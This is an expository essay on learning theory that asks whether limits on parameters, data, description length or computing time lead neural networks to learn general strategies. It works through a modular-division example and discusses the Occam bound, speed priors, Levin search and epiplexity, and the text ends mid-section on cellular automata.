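# Whether training under compute or simplicity constraints produces more general learned strategies

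## What is being constrained, and what counts as a general strategy

Machine learning means fitting a computer model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. In a neural network, the most common kind of model today, training adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs match the examples. A good match doesn't show how the network gets its answers. It may have stored them one by one, or it may try candidates until one works, rely on a patchwork of special-case rules, or use a method that would also work on problems that weren't in its training. Researchers disagree about whether tight limits on a model's size, computing time or data lead it to learn a method that works on new problems, or just make it worse.

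The argument for scarcity is that a model without enough room to store answers has to find whatever regularity lies behind them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found something similar when they trained hundreds of language models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised until they reached capacity, and only then began to learn reusable patterns. Chen (2025), in *Constraint Breeds Generalization*, takes the brain as the example to follow and argues that its tight energy budget forces it to discard noise and keep what stays constant.

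By contrast, Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls hard restrictions on what a model can represent unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because the true pattern may be more complex than the restriction allows. Networks also seem to have a simplicity bias, a tendency to find simple functions among the many that fit the data, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) conjectures that this bias grows stronger as networks get bigger. If so, shrinking a network would weaken the bias toward simple functions that proponents of scarcity want it to have.

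In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, given a system's built-in knowledge and experience. By this definition, skill gained through unlimited data doesn't count for much, and Chollet tried to design the ARC puzzles so that they couldn't be solved that way. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computation win in the end, while building in human insight helps for a time and then plateaus. The two views can be compatible because Chollet's limits apply to data and prior knowledge, so a system could learn from few examples while using the plentiful computation Sutton favors.

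### Three ways to solve one equation

One example task is to solve ax = b for x in arithmetic modulo 113, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 112. Here a is between 1 and 112, and b is between 0 and 112. Because 113 is prime, each equation has exactly one answer. For 30x = 2, the answer is 98, because 30 × 98 is 2,940, which is 2 more than 26 × 113.

A learner could store every answer in a table. There are 112 × 113 = 12,656 possible equations, and writing down one number out of 113 takes about 6.8 bits, so the table needs about 86,000 bits. Storing the answers to training cases like this is called memorisation. It takes a long description but runs quickly, because each answer needs only one lookup.

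A program could also solve ax = b modulo 113 by multiplying a by 0, 1, 2 and so on until the product is b. As with other brute-force searches, the program is tiny but slow, needing up to 113 multiplications (99 for 30x = 2).

Euclid's algorithm, a method more than two thousand years old for finding common divisors, can be used to solve 30x = 2 modulo 113 by repeated division. Dividing 113 by 30 leaves a remainder of 23. Each later step divides the previous divisor by the previous remainder, so 30 divided by 23 leaves 7, 23 divided by 7 leaves 2, and 7 divided by 2 leaves 1. Working back through these divisions gives 1 = 49 × 30 − 13 × 113, so 49 × 30 equals 1 modulo 113. Multiplying both sides of 30x = 2 by 49 then gives x = 98. For numbers of this size, a theorem that Gabriel Lamé proved in 1844 limits the algorithm to at most nine divisions.

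| Strategy | Length of description | Work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Table of all answers | about 86,000 bits | 1 lookup |
| Trying every x | say 200 bits | up to 113 multiplications |
| Euclid's algorithm | say 600 bits | at most 9 division steps |

The two program lengths are round figures for illustration; the real ones depend on the programming language.

A general strategy is a learned method that keeps giving right answers on inputs unlike those in training. Inverses modulo 113 can be found with a lookup table, by trial search, or with Euclid's algorithm. If the modulus changes to 127, the table is useless, but the other two methods still work. For a prime of a hundred digits, however, trial search could need something like 10^100 multiplications, while Euclid's algorithm needs at most five hundred divisions. Brute force is therefore general in principle, but not under any realistic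 time limit. Researchers have long disagreed about whether to call it general. After a search program beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as Sutton recalls, chess researchers complained that brute force "was not a general strategy". Sutton counts search among the most general methods, on the assumption that computation keeps getting cheaper.

Chollet's standard is stricter. By that standard, a program that plays tic-tac-toe by going through every position does not generalise at all, and neither does a sorting algorithm with a proof of correctness, because neither involves any uncertainty. Euclid's algorithm would not qualify either, and only a learner that worked it out from examples would. The looser standard is more practical for comparing trained networks because it applies to the method the network learned.

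Many strategies are more general than a lookup table but less general than Euclid's algorithm. A heuristic is a rule that is right on a limited range of inputs. For example, "if a divides b exactly, answer b ÷ a" solves 30x = 60 but not 30x = 2. If a divided b exactly in every training equation, ordinary division would be a shortcut, meaning a rule that is simpler than the intended one and fits the training data but fails elsewhere.

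### Six things to limit

Parameter count is the limit people usually have in mind, because it is easy to look up. It approximates capacity, meaning how much a model can store or express. Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models on random strings of bits, which have no pattern to learn, so anything a model retained had to be memorized. GPT-type models, the design behind most chatbots, held about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that rate also holds for very small networks, the division table would fill roughly 24,000 parameters, and a much smaller network could not hold it. But a network with room for the table doesn't have to memorize it. Wilson considers parameter counts a poor proxy for complexity and reports that models with more parameters can take less memory to store after training than models with fewer.

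Training can also constrain the size of a network's weights, the parameters that scale the signals inside it. Weight decay is a training penalty that pulls the weights toward zero, which discourages complicated solutions without forbidding them. Wilson illustrates the difference by fitting three polynomials to the same data: one with terms up to x², one with terms up to x¹⁵, and one with terms up to x¹⁵ but a rising penalty on the higher terms. The penalised polynomial did as well as the others or better at every amount of data, on both simple and complicated targets. Wilson takes this as a reason to prefer soft pressure toward simplicity over a hard cap. The reason is fair, though a penalty that rises term by term is easier to design for polynomials than for networks.

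Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a model, or to write down data given a model. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model that minimises the sum of the two. The length of the shortest program that produces an object is called its Kolmogorov complexity. No procedure can compute it in general, so researchers use stand-ins such as the size of a compressed file. Models that fit their data and compress well have formal guarantees for new data from the same source. Chollet gives a small example of what can go wrong with other data. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule is "true if above zero", which mislabels a new point, −0.1, that is "true". A longer program that stored both original points and copied the label of the nearest one would have labelled it correctly.

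Training compute is the arithmetic spent on fitting a model, and inference compute is the arithmetic spent each time it answers. One can be large while the other is small. For example, finding Euclid's algorithm from examples might take an enormous amount of training, but using it takes nine steps. Chollet lists both as kinds of efficiency separate from information efficiency, and leaves them out of the definition of intelligence.

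Unlike the other constraints, limiting data can favour memorisation. The answers to fifty division equations take about 340 bits to store, while Euclid's program takes 600 or so, so a learner that followed MDL would store the answers. With all 12,656 equations, the program takes fewer bits than the answers. A post by Dmitry on the forum LessWrong describes the same tradeoff with French verbs. A programmer short of memory keeps the routine for regular verbs, which covers many cases per line of code, and drops the irregular ones. With few examples, though, memorising single data points becomes as worthwhile as learning any rule that covers only a handful of cases. The word "constraint" is therefore too broad, since limiting memory and limiting data can have opposite effects.

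### What each penalty removes

Penalizing the three solvers for description length alone rules out the table but selects trial search, which is 400 bits shorter than Euclid's algorithm. Penalizing them for time alone rules out trial search but selects the table. Neither penalty by itself selects Euclid's algorithm, which a mathematician would call the right method.

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) consider tasks where a checker can verify any proposed answer, as a single multiplication does for ax = b. With unlimited time, a system can always solve such a task by trying every candidate, without needing to learn anything. They call systems that work this way savants, and they expect very large models with unlimited computing time to drift toward this behavior.

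Penalizing both program length and number of steps changes the result. Let the total penalty be the program's length in bits plus λ times the number of steps, where λ is the penalty per step in bits. A lookup, a multiplication and a division step each count as one step, which slightly favors Euclid's algorithm because each division also requires some bookkeeping. The total penalty is 86,000 + λ for the table, 200 + 113λ for trial search, and 600 + 9λ for Euclid's algorithm. Euclid's algorithm has the lowest penalty when λ is between about 4 and about 10,700. Trial search has the lowest penalty below that range, and the table has the lowest above it.

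A fourth strategy narrows that margin. Since x is b times the inverse of a, a learner could store only the 112 inverses, which take some 760 bits, and multiply. With 100 bits allowed for the code, the total is about 860 + 2λ, which is lower than Euclid's once λ exceeds about 37. At modulus 113, the rule therefore has little advantage over a clever partial table. With a ten-digit prime, the list of inverses would run to billions of entries, while Euclid's program would grow by only a couple of dozen bits. Whether a limit favours the general strategy depends on how large the task is relative to the budget, and a toy task may be too small for the general strategy to be worth having.

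### Telling strategies apart

Nobody can read a network's strategy off its training score, so researchers look for inputs on which the candidate strategies would behave differently.

The usual check is to hold back some inputs during training. If a network is trained on 70% of the division equations and tested on the rest, a pure table can only guess, and is right about 1 time in 113. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, studied such guesses by training networks from different random starting points on images with the same randomly assigned labels. On unseen images these networks disagreed with one another, whereas networks that had learned real categories tended to agree. However, a held-out test can't distinguish trial search from Euclid's algorithm, because both pass it. It can also miss rote learning. As Dmitry points out, irregular verbs are about as common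 in the held-out part of a French text as in the training part, so a model that learned them by rote scores well on both.

Measuring memorisation in bits is a finer version of the held-out test. Morris and colleagues call a training example memorised to the extent that the model helps compress it further than a reference model that captures how the data arise in general. In their example, a model that can do arithmetic may produce all 31 digits of 2^100 without having stored any of them. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) applies a similar measure to sequences from an artificial grammar. A model that knows nothing scores 0 bits on a sequence and one that knows the grammar perfectly scores −14.51, so any further drop on familiar sequences must come from memory of those sequences. The method of Morris and colleagues can miss memorisation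 when a task has one exact answer. A reference model that knows modular division already predicts every entry in the table, so the method would find no memorisation in a network that had only stored the table, and could not distinguish it from one that computes the answers.

Length generalisation is a harsher test of whether a strategy is general. It means getting long inputs right after training on short ones, such as adding twenty-digit numbers after training on five-digit ones. If the test limits the number of steps, it also detects brute-force strategies.

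Length generalisation is one case of out-of-distribution generalisation, which is performance on inputs drawn from a different source than the training data. Chen trained small networks to read handwritten digits that had passed through one of twelve encodings, then tested them on the other eleven. Networks trained on encodings that damp small differences stayed accurate across the range, while those trained on encodings that amplify them did well on their own encoding but collapsed on many others. This is evidence that constraint produces more general strategies. However, the benefit appeared in spiking networks, whose units fire in pulses as nerve cells do, and not in ordinary recurrent networks given the same inputs. More constraint also did not always help. When Chen's networks had to balance a pole under unfamiliar physics, their scores dropped by 38.6 points with moderate damping and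 53.1 with strong damping.

Researchers sometimes test language models by rewording a famous brainteaser so that its answer becomes trivial. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* notes that models often still give the old answer. It cautions against reading too much into this, because a model can rely on memorisation for questions close to a well-known riddle and still reason properly elsewhere. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise finds that memorisation in some areas can coexist with broad generalisation. A single failure of this kind shows that a model has stored an answer, but it is little evidence about what else the model has learned.

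Examining a network's internal activity can sometimes settle that. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had learned four-digit addition and then memorised wrong answers mixed into the training data. The experimenters took a model that had memorised the errors and, without changing its parameters, replaced the activity of certain internal layers with activity recorded before the memorisation. Most of the memorised errors disappeared, and accuracy on held-out sums returned to 100%. The model had kept its method for adding and stored the wrong answers on top of it, through small changes to the activity of individual units.

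## What learning theory promises for simple solutions

A model can fit its training data by capturing the underlying pattern or by luck. The Occam bound, a result in learning theory named after Occam's razor, limits how much of the fit is likely to be luck, and the limit is tighter for models with shorter descriptions. This is the main mathematical reason to expect that limiting description length helps models generalize.

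### The Occam bound

Suppose each model that a learner could return has a codeword, a string of L bits that describes it, and that someone fixed the codewords before seeing any data. Suppose too that no codeword is the beginning of another, which makes the code a prefix code. The training set consists of n independent examples from one source. A model's training error is the fraction of these that it gets wrong, and its true error is its chance of getting a new example from that source wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all the models at once:

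true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With 100,000 training examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the square root comes to about 0.06 for a model of 1,000 bits, so a model that gets 3% of its training examples wrong gets at most about 9% of new ones wrong. For a model of 100,000 bits, the square root comes to about 0.59. A bound that loose is nearly useless, since answering yes-or-no questions by coin flip gives an error rate of only 0.5.

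The proof, which Wilson gives in full, starts with a single model chosen before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, bounds the chance that the model's true error exceeds its training error by more than t at e^(−2nt²). But a learner picks its model after seeing the data, and among enough candidates some will fit by luck. The proof therefore divides the total risk of failure, δ, among the candidates, and a model of L bits gets δ × 2^(−L). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to that share and solving for t gives the square root above.

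The shares add up to at most δ because of the prefix code. If someone tosses a coin repeatedly and writes the results as bits, the chance that the sequence begins with a particular codeword of L bits is 2^(−L). The sequence can't begin with two different codewords, so these chances sum to at most 1. The chance that at least one model exceeds its limit is then at most δ, however the learner chose its model. Short models get tight limits because there are few of them. At most 2^k models can have descriptions of k bits or fewer, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a large training set by accident.

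According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs*, turning an ordinary file of L bits into a prefix code adds only 2 log₂ L + 1 bits, or about 21 bits for a 1,000-bit file.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) adds that a code whose length is known in advance needs no conversion, so a network's code length is at most its number of parameters times the bits per parameter. For a million parameters of 16 bits each, the bound on the gap in the running example is 7.4, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. Researchers therefore compress the trained network before calculating the bound. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Wilson reports a guarantee of at most 16.6% error for a network with millions of parameters.

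A model with no training errors gets a better guarantee. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that such a model's true error is at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n, which is 0.7% for the 1,000-bit model.

Both versions of the bound cover only new examples from the same source as the training data, because the proof compares averages over that source. In an example from the same paper, a learner must recognise strings made of some 0s followed by equally many 1s, and it trains on every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a list of those two can be shorter than a rule that counts. If it is, a learner that returns the shortest fitting model will return the list, which is correct for every string of up to four symbols but wrongly rejects 000111. This error doesn't violate the bound, which doesn't cover strings of six symbols.

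### The choice of language

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is the ideal case of preferring short descriptions. To predict the next bit of a sequence, it considers every possible program for a universal computer, one that can imitate any other, and keeps the programs whose output begins with the bits seen so far. It weights each program's prediction by 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. This weight is the probability of getting that program by flipping a coin for each bit.

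A predictor's loss on each bit can be measured as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. On any sequence, the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor exceeds that of any computable rival by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of the rival's program (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*). It would therefore eventually learn any pattern that a computer can generate.

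No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and no computable predictor can match its guarantee of learning to predict every sequence that a program can generate. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor then never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. Approximations that cap the number of steps are computable, so they lose the guarantee too.

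A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. A solver for the previous section's division task would take only a few bits in a language with a built-in command for inverses modulo a prime, but so would the table for 113 in a language that came with it. The usual defence is that programs can be translated between any two universal languages, so description lengths differ by at most the length of a translator. Wilson puts that length at kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of training data. It matters more with less data. For example, adding one kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, to the 1,000-bit model raises its gap from 0.06 to 0.18.

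Sterkenburg raises a deeper objection, that "prefer simplicity" is empty advice until someone names the language in which simplicity is measured. Giving an outcome probability p amounts to describing it in log₂(1/p) bits, so every predictor, however perverse, gives higher probability to outcomes that have shorter descriptions in some language. Choosing the language therefore means assuming which patterns are likely.

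The Occam bound holds for any prefix code, including one that gives its shortest codewords to complicated models. The only restriction is that not every model can have a short codeword. Choosing a code amounts to guessing which models will fit the data, and the bound is useful only if the guess is good.

### Networks too large for the classical theory

Classical statistical learning theory measures the capacity of whole classes of models, commonly by VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class can fit whatever their labels. If the VC dimension is finite, then with enough data, training error is close to true error for every model in the class. The smaller the VC dimension, the less data is needed. The number of parameters is a poor guide to VC dimension. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx),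 which have one parameter but infinite VC dimension. The paper draws two pieces of advice from the classical theory: keep the class small, or use a large class and give up some fit for simplicity.

In a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, image-recognition networks reached nearly perfect training accuracy even after the experimenters replaced the labels with random ones. The class of functions these networks can learn is evidently large, yet the same networks did well on new images when trained on the real labels. They still did well, though slightly less so, when the experimenters switched off weight decay and two other standard constraints. These constraints helped a little but weren't the main reason the networks generalised.

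Noisy labels make the difficulty worse. Suppose a tenth of the labels in a yes-or-no task are wrong at random, and a network fits all 100,000 training labels. Its training error is zero, but its true error is at least 10% because new labels are just as noisy, so no valid bound on the gap between the two can fall below 10%, however much data there is. The Occam bound is much looser. Recording which labels are wrong takes about 47,000 bits on average, so even the version for models without training errors allows an error of about a third.

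Test error can also change with network size in a way classical theory doesn't predict. As a network grows, test error falls and then rises, peaking around the size at which the network can just fit all its training data. Beyond that size it often falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues named this double descent in 2019, although Wilson traces it back to 1989. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the peak mainly to variance, which is how much the learned function depends on the particular training sample. Near the peak, fitting every example can make variance very large. With many more parameters, many different parameter settings fit the data, and training can settle on one that gives a less erratic function. Mislabelled examples make the peak much higher, according to research reviewed in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content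 of Neural Representations* (2025).

Double descent is weaker evidence for large networks than it may seem. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that it depends on measuring complexity by the number of parameters. They don't expect it under suitable regularization, such as early stopping, and they note that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Where it does occur, shrinking a very large network toward the interpolation threshold raises its test error.

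### An inbuilt preference for simple functions

One reply is that networks can express almost any function, but most of those functions rarely arise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this on functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no answer. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128 possible functions. A function's answers form a 128-bit string, and they used the compressibility of that string to measure the function's complexity, K. They then set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time.

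The probability that a random network computes a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two trends cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. By contrast, a learner that chose uniformly among all functions would almost always pick a complicated one.

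Mingard's group weakened the bias toward simple functions by starting one type of network with larger random weights. They trained on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2^64 functions that fit perfectly, and tested on the rest. A learner that chose at random, with equal probability, among these functions did no better than chance. Networks with the weakened bias did much worse than ordinary ones when the target was simple, even though they still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. Both kinds of network did badly when the target was very complicated. A simplicity bias evidently has to be very strong to help, and it helps only if the target is simple.

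The same experimenters also imposed a constraint by discarding every learned function above a chosen complexity. When this cap was below the target's complexity, the learners typically couldn't fit the training data. They did best when the cap equaled the target's complexity. As the cap rose further, the error of the learner without a bias grew steadily, while that of the ordinary network barely changed. The cap was therefore nearly redundant for the network, whose own bias already limited the error, but useful for the learner without one. Choosing the best cap also required knowing the target's complexity.

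Mingard's group didn't test whether adding parameters strengthens the bias. Wilson argues that it does, citing measurements in which larger networks had fewer effective parameters (those determined by the data) after training. One possible reason is that functions that change little when the parameters change slightly tend to be simple, and take up a growing share of the possible settings as a network grows. In some experiments, guessing parameters at random until a guess fitted the data produced networks that generalise competitively. Wilson still calls the cause of the stronger bias an open question.

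### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation changes what the word "simple" applies to. In the classical theory it applies to a class of models, and a theorem connects the capacity of the class to generalisation. In the newer accounts it applies to a single function with small weights, a smooth shape or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for any of these properties, and they think calling these properties "simplicity" hides the lack of one. A small class can contain complicated models. The classical guarantee applies to a class of just two models, for example, however complicated each one is.

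The Occam bound looks like the theorem that critics say is missing, because its term L is the length of a single model. They reply that such bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data happen to be short in the code chosen beforehand, which is an assumption about the data. The proof supports this reply, because it relies only on short codewords being scarce and would work equally well for a code that gave them to convoluted models.

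But we can test whether a trained network is compressible by compressing it, so we don't have to assume it. If the file is small, the guarantee holds for that network on new data from the same source, and Wilson is right to count this as a real result. It shows that the network will generalise, but doesn't explain why networks trained on photographs are compressible.

In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate description length without compressing the network. They consider a sender who transmits the labels of a training set, block by block, to a receiver who already has the images and an identical untrained network. After each block, both sides train on everything sent so far, so later labels become easier to predict and take fewer bits. The estimate is the total number of bits sent, minus the number the labels would have taken if both sides had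 started with the fully trained network. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, this estimate had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, compared with 0.08 for an earlier estimate of the information in a network's parameters.

Some of that agreement is built into the measure, because each block's code length reflects how well a partly trained network predicts labels it hasn't seen. The proof that ties the measure to description length also relies on a condition that fails under strong memorisation and that nobody can check directly. The correlation is good evidence that the measure tracks generalisation, but weaker evidence that short descriptions cause generalisation.

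Explaining why a bias toward simple functions works requires some claim about the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider whether the world itself is simple, but find this hard to defend in general. People may also make data simpler through how they collect and sort it, or simplicity may hold only in certain fields. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) offers evidence for broad simplicity. Networks can compress the labels of real datasets, and the bias of networks designed for images is useful even on unrelated tables of data. Teney and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the simplicity bias of standard networks is nearly ideal for images but inadequate for tables. If they are right, extra pressure toward the same kind of simplicity would help in some fields and do harm in others.

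### Constraining a learner on purpose

Even where the Occam bound applies, it limits only the gap between training error and true error. A constraint that makes a model fit its training data poorly can close that gap and still leave the model useless. Yang, Shi and colleagues trained 99 networks on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class version of the task, and the three that combined a small size with very strong weight decay classified fewer than a quarter of their training examples correctly.

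A hard restriction on the class of models also does little to improve the error guarantee on data like the training data. Yang, Li and colleagues calculate that making a class a million times larger adds only log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, to the description of each model. With 100,000 examples and no training errors, that raises the upper bound on error by about 0.01 percentage points.

A restriction can matter far more on unfamiliar data. The same researchers trained small networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions step by step. One network could read the full record of its working, while another could read only the subproblem it was solving. Both got 99.6% of answers right on the longer records within the training range. On records 1.5 to 2 times as long as the training limit, the restricted network still got 99.6% right, while the other got 14.2%.

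The researchers also proved that a learner which solves a subproblem correctly in training, and can't see what surrounds it, will still solve it when the surroundings change. The proof doesn't cover new subproblems. It also depends on the designers knowing that the surroundings were irrelevant, and they couldn't have learned that from a general preference for short descriptions.

The Occam bound also ignores running time. Suppose each of the three solvers for division modulo 113 answers 10,000 randomly drawn equations correctly. At 95% confidence, the bound guarantees an error of at most 4.2% for Euclid's algorithm at 600 bits and 1.4% for trial search at 200 bits, but gives no useful guarantee for the table at 86,000 bits. Trial search has the best guarantee, just as it ranked first under a penalty on length alone. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior is a weighting that penalizes computing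 time as well as length.

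## What theory says about limits on computing time

The speed prior builds on an idea of Leonid Levin, who put a program's length and its running time on one scale. The Levin complexity of a string is the lowest value that the following sum takes among all programs that output the string:

program length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

Doubling the running time therefore adds as much to the sum as one more bit of program.

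This exchange rate comes from a program search method that *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes. The search runs in phases. In phase i, each program of length L ≤ i bits gets 2^(i − L) steps, so a program one bit shorter gets twice the time. A program finishes in phase i if its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. If the programs form a prefix code, their shares of the time add up to at most 1, as in the proof of the Occam bound, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps. Levin complexity is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time that someone with no prior knowledge would need to find and run a program.

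For division modulo 113, the penalty for time makes little difference. Trial search's 113 multiplications add 6.8 bits and the nine divisions of Euclid's algorithm add 3.2, so Euclid's penalty is less than 4 bits smaller. For a prime of 256 bits (about 77 decimal digits), trial search could need nearly 2^256 multiplications and Euclid's algorithm about 370 divisions, which would make Euclid's penalty about 247 bits smaller.

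The table below adds the program lengths assumed earlier, 200 bits for trial search and 600 for Euclid's algorithm. Each program receives the modulus as part of the question.

| Strategy | Levin's sum at modulus 113 | Levin's sum at a 256-bit modulus |
|---|---|---|
| Table of all answers | about 86,000 bits | about 2^520 bits |
| List of inverses | about 861 bits | about 2^264 bits |
| Trying every x | about 207 bits | about 456 bits |
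| Euclid's algorithm | about 603 bits | about 609 bits |

Trial search has the lowest sum in both columns, even though at 256 bits it would take about 10^59 seconds on a machine doing a billion billion multiplications a second. With these program lengths, Euclid's algorithm has a lower sum than trial search only when the modulus reaches about 410 bits. If the program for Euclid's algorithm were 100 bits longer than the one for trial search, that threshold would fall to about 107 bits.

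A penalty proportional to the number of steps is much heavier than the one in Levin's measure. At one bit per step, Euclid's algorithm has the lower penalty once the modulus exceeds about 410. Under Levin's measure, the modulus must reach 124 digits. The form of the time penalty can therefore determine whether brute force or the better algorithm wins.

### The speed prior

Solomonoff's method gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L), however long the program runs. Schmidhuber's speed prior gives a program that takes t steps a weight of about 2^(−2L)/t. Filan and colleagues also study a variant with the weight 2^(−L)/t, which follows Levin's sum exactly. The factor of 2 in Schmidhuber's version doubles the penalty on length relative to time, so Euclid's algorithm would receive more weight than trial search only once the modulus reached about 810 bits.

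Penalizing computing time makes the prior computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but computing it remains impractical. The best general methods that Filan and colleagues give take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. They also prove that neither prior can be computed in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

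The guarantee for predictions is also narrower than Solomonoff's. Filan and colleagues prove that when a program generates a sequence in polynomial time without randomness, a predictor based on either prior makes a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. For sequences with a random element, they bound the extra loss of their own variant but leave the question open for Schmidhuber's prior. A speed prior assumes that the world's patterns are quick to compute as well as short to describe. That assumption can be wrong, just as the choice of language can be a poor one.

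### Solving without learning

Achille and Soatto apply Levin's idea to language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Such a model could take many routes to an answer, each with some probability. For each route, they divide the number of steps by the probability that the model takes it. They use the lowest result, τ, to measure how long a solution takes.

Because τ divides time by probability, lucky guesses don't lower it. Suppose the task is to find a secret string of n bits. One machine tries all 2^n strings. Another guesses the first k bits at random and tries every ending, which takes only 2^(n − k) steps but succeeds with probability 2^(−k). For both machines, τ is 2^n. The logarithm of τ is Levin's sum with the negative logarithm of the route's probability in place of the program's length.

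Training speeds up the search for a solution by making good routes more probable. If a model becomes 1,024 times as likely to take the right route, a gain of 10 bits of information, a search guided by its probabilities finishes 1,024 times faster. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the speed-up equals the number of bits that the training data share with the solution. They measure the value of learning in time because, when answers can be checked, a solver that keeps trying will eventually find a correct one.

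If computing time is unlimited, learning has no value by this measure, because brute force already achieves the highest possible reward. In chess, a system with unlimited computing power could find the best move by following every line of play to the end, without having learned what makes a position good.

If an untrained solver needs S steps and the budget allows T, the solver must get at least log₂(S/T) bits from its training. That minimum is 196 bits for division with a 256-bit modulus and a budget of 2^60 multiplications, and zero for division modulo 113 with a budget of 113 multiplications.

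Achille and Soatto use this argument to sketch a curve of how much information a model might learn as developers increase its size and time budget together. At first the model stores more information because it has more room. Eventually it can solve every task within the budget. From then on, it needs to have learned less as the time budget grows, until it can solve the tasks by brute force without having learned anything. They call this end of the curve the savant regime. The curve illustrates their argument and isn't based on measurements.

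The argument shows that learning becomes unnecessary, not that it disappears. When computing time is unlimited, a system that knows Euclid's algorithm gets the same reward as one that tries every number, so the reward does not favor dropping the algorithm. What a network learns also depends on which solutions its training procedure can reach. Moreover, learning becomes unnecessary only when the available computing time is large relative to the task. Trial search on a 256-bit modulus will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, although many smaller problems become feasible as computers improve. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that their setting is narrow, since in most real problems a system must also learn what counts as a good answer.

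One proposal is to subtract a time penalty, λ log τ, from the reward, where τ is the number of computing steps and λ sets how much time matters. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and λ is 0.01 per bit. With a 256-bit modulus, trial search would score −1.56 and Euclid's algorithm 0.91, so the penalty discourages brute force. With a modulus of 113, the scores would be 0.93 and 0.97, which leaves little pressure to learn the algorithm. A stored table would score the full 1.00, because it answers in one step and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so on a small task the penalty favours memorisation over the algorithm.

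Achille and Soatto concede that an animal might do best to learn the laws of physics, but if applying them takes too long, it may survive better with case-by-case rules, such as how fast a feather falls. The rule about the feather fails in a vacuum. In their main setting such rules do no harm, because a checker rejects wrong answers. They therefore recommend that a reasoning system take in as much useful information from its training data as it can, whereas minimum description length (MDL) and related methods penalise information in the model to prevent overfitting.

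Their theory also implies that a simple world leaves little to learn, contrary to the usual view that simple worlds are easier to learn from. This is because the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the length of the shortest description of the process that generates the tasks. The limit can be far above what a single algorithm needs. If a process that produces division problems with worked solutions took 700 bits to describe, the limit would allow a speed-up of 2^700, while Euclid's algorithm needs only about 2^247 at 256 bits. The limit matters more for a system that has to keep improving across many kinds of task.

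### Epiplexity

A time limit can also make the best description of some data longer. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure this by adding a deadline to the MDL principle. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time budget T, and pick the one that minimises this sum:

program length + expected bits needed to encode the data with the program's help

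The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and the remaining bits are the data's time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure that an observer with that budget can extract, while the entropy captures what still looks random.

A string of coin flips has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, since no program can do much better than assign equal odds. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator comes from a short program, so an observer with unlimited time could describe it briefly. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, an observer limited to polynomial time can't tell it from coin flips, and Finzi and colleagues prove that its epiplexity for such an observer is close to zero.

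A limit on computing time can increase the amount of structure worth learning. Chess is an example. Its rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program that examined every line of play would find the best strategy if it had enough time. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, has networks with tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues regard the information in those networks as a product of computation, needed only by an observer who cannot search exhaustively.

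They tested the idea on an elementary cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update at once at each step. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 54, a 0 becomes 1 if at least one neighbour is 1, and a 1 stays 1 only if both neighbours are 0. This rule produces patterns called gliders, which travel along the row and interact when they collide.

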